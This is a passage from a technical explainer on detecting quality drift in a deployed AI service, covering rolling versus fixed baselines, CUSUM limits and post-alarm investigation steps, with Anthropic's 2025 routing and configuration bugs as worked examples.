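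A rolling baseline also limits how long a sudden shift remains detectable. Helm and colleagues prove that, for independent values, the alarm rate returns to normal once the shift has lasted as long as the window. They also argue that a large enough shift remains detectable until then, but their calculation leaves out how much the shift inflates the window's standard deviation.

When a fraction a of the window comes from after a shift of δ standard deviations, new values average (1 − a)δ above the window's mean, and the window's standard deviation grows from 1 to about √(1 + a(1 − a)δ²). For a very large shift, the ratio of that difference to the standard deviation approaches √((1 − a)/a), which falls below the alarm threshold of 3 once a exceeds 10%. With a 200-step window, even an enormous shift stops causing alarms after about 20 steps. A shift of four standard deviations causes an alarm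 with probability 84% on the first step, 14% after 20 steps and 0.1% after 50.

CUSUM has the same problem if its reference is a rolling baseline, because it can accumulate evidence only while the shift is entering the window. Slow changes are even harder to detect, because the baseline can move with them and CUSUM may never raise an alarm.

For hourly metrics, 200 steps is a little over eight days. With a baseline of this length, the routing error of 5 August would have counted as normal by 14 August, three weeks before Anthropic fixed it. The company could instead compute the baseline from data that is four to eight weeks old. This would keep a lasting shift out of the baseline for four weeks, but the baseline would adapt more slowly to new traffic. A fixed baseline from the last release known to work well is a useful second comparison, especially for test prompts, which do not change with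 the traffic.

### After an alarm

An operator with a rolling baseline should stop updating it as soon as an alarm goes off, so that the baseline doesn't absorb the change during the investigation. Engineers can compare the CUSUM's estimate of the change-point with a record of every new model, prompt, server setting and judge version. Anthropic says that in 2025 it had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and such a record would have helped.

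It makes sense to check for changed traffic before blaming the model. The operator can recalculate the metric with each client's share of requests held at its baseline level. In the earlier example of two clients, this returns the overall refusal rate to 2.8%, so the change came from the traffic. If the recalculated rate also rises, the cause could still be harder questions from the same clients. For judge scores, the operator can use the current judge to rescore stored answers from before the alarm. If their scores have changed too, the change came from the judge.

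The next step is to rerun the reference tests under the conditions users have. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. In 2026, many of its employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and the company now plans to have more of them use the public build. Tests also have to reach the fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, an operator needs 373 tests in separate sessions for a 95% chance that at least one is misrouted. If 16% do, 18 tests are enough. Testing each group of servers directly is more efficient.

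Reading the affected conversations can help, but privacy rules may prevent it. Anthropic's engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not reported. Most of these checks would need only each request's scores, server group and software version, which the company in the running example could store without the request's text.

Whether the baseline should change depends on the cause. If the investigation finds a fault, the operator should repair it, keep the old baseline and restart the detection statistic at zero once the repair has reached all users. Anthropic released a fix for the routing error on 4 September 2025, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. InfoQ reports that one user found the 2026 length-limit instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

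After an intentional change, such as a new model, the old baseline no longer applies and the operator has to collect new reference data. The operator should first confirm with test prompts that the new behaviour is acceptable, because otherwise the new baseline may include a fault. Meanwhile, an alarm with a ceiling set by policy can keep running, because it does not depend on how the previous model behaved.

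If nobody finds a cause, the operator should keep the old baseline and leave the unusual hours in the reference data, removing only hours with a confirmed fault. Dropping every hour more than two standard deviations from the mean would lower the estimated standard deviation of a normally distributed metric by 12%. Limits set at three estimated standard deviations would then produce about three times as many false alarms.

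Each restart also adds another chance of a false alarm. If the company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year and expects up to 12 monitoring periods, it can allow a 0.42% chance in each. This raises the log threshold by log 12, or about 2.5, compared with a single period of the same length.
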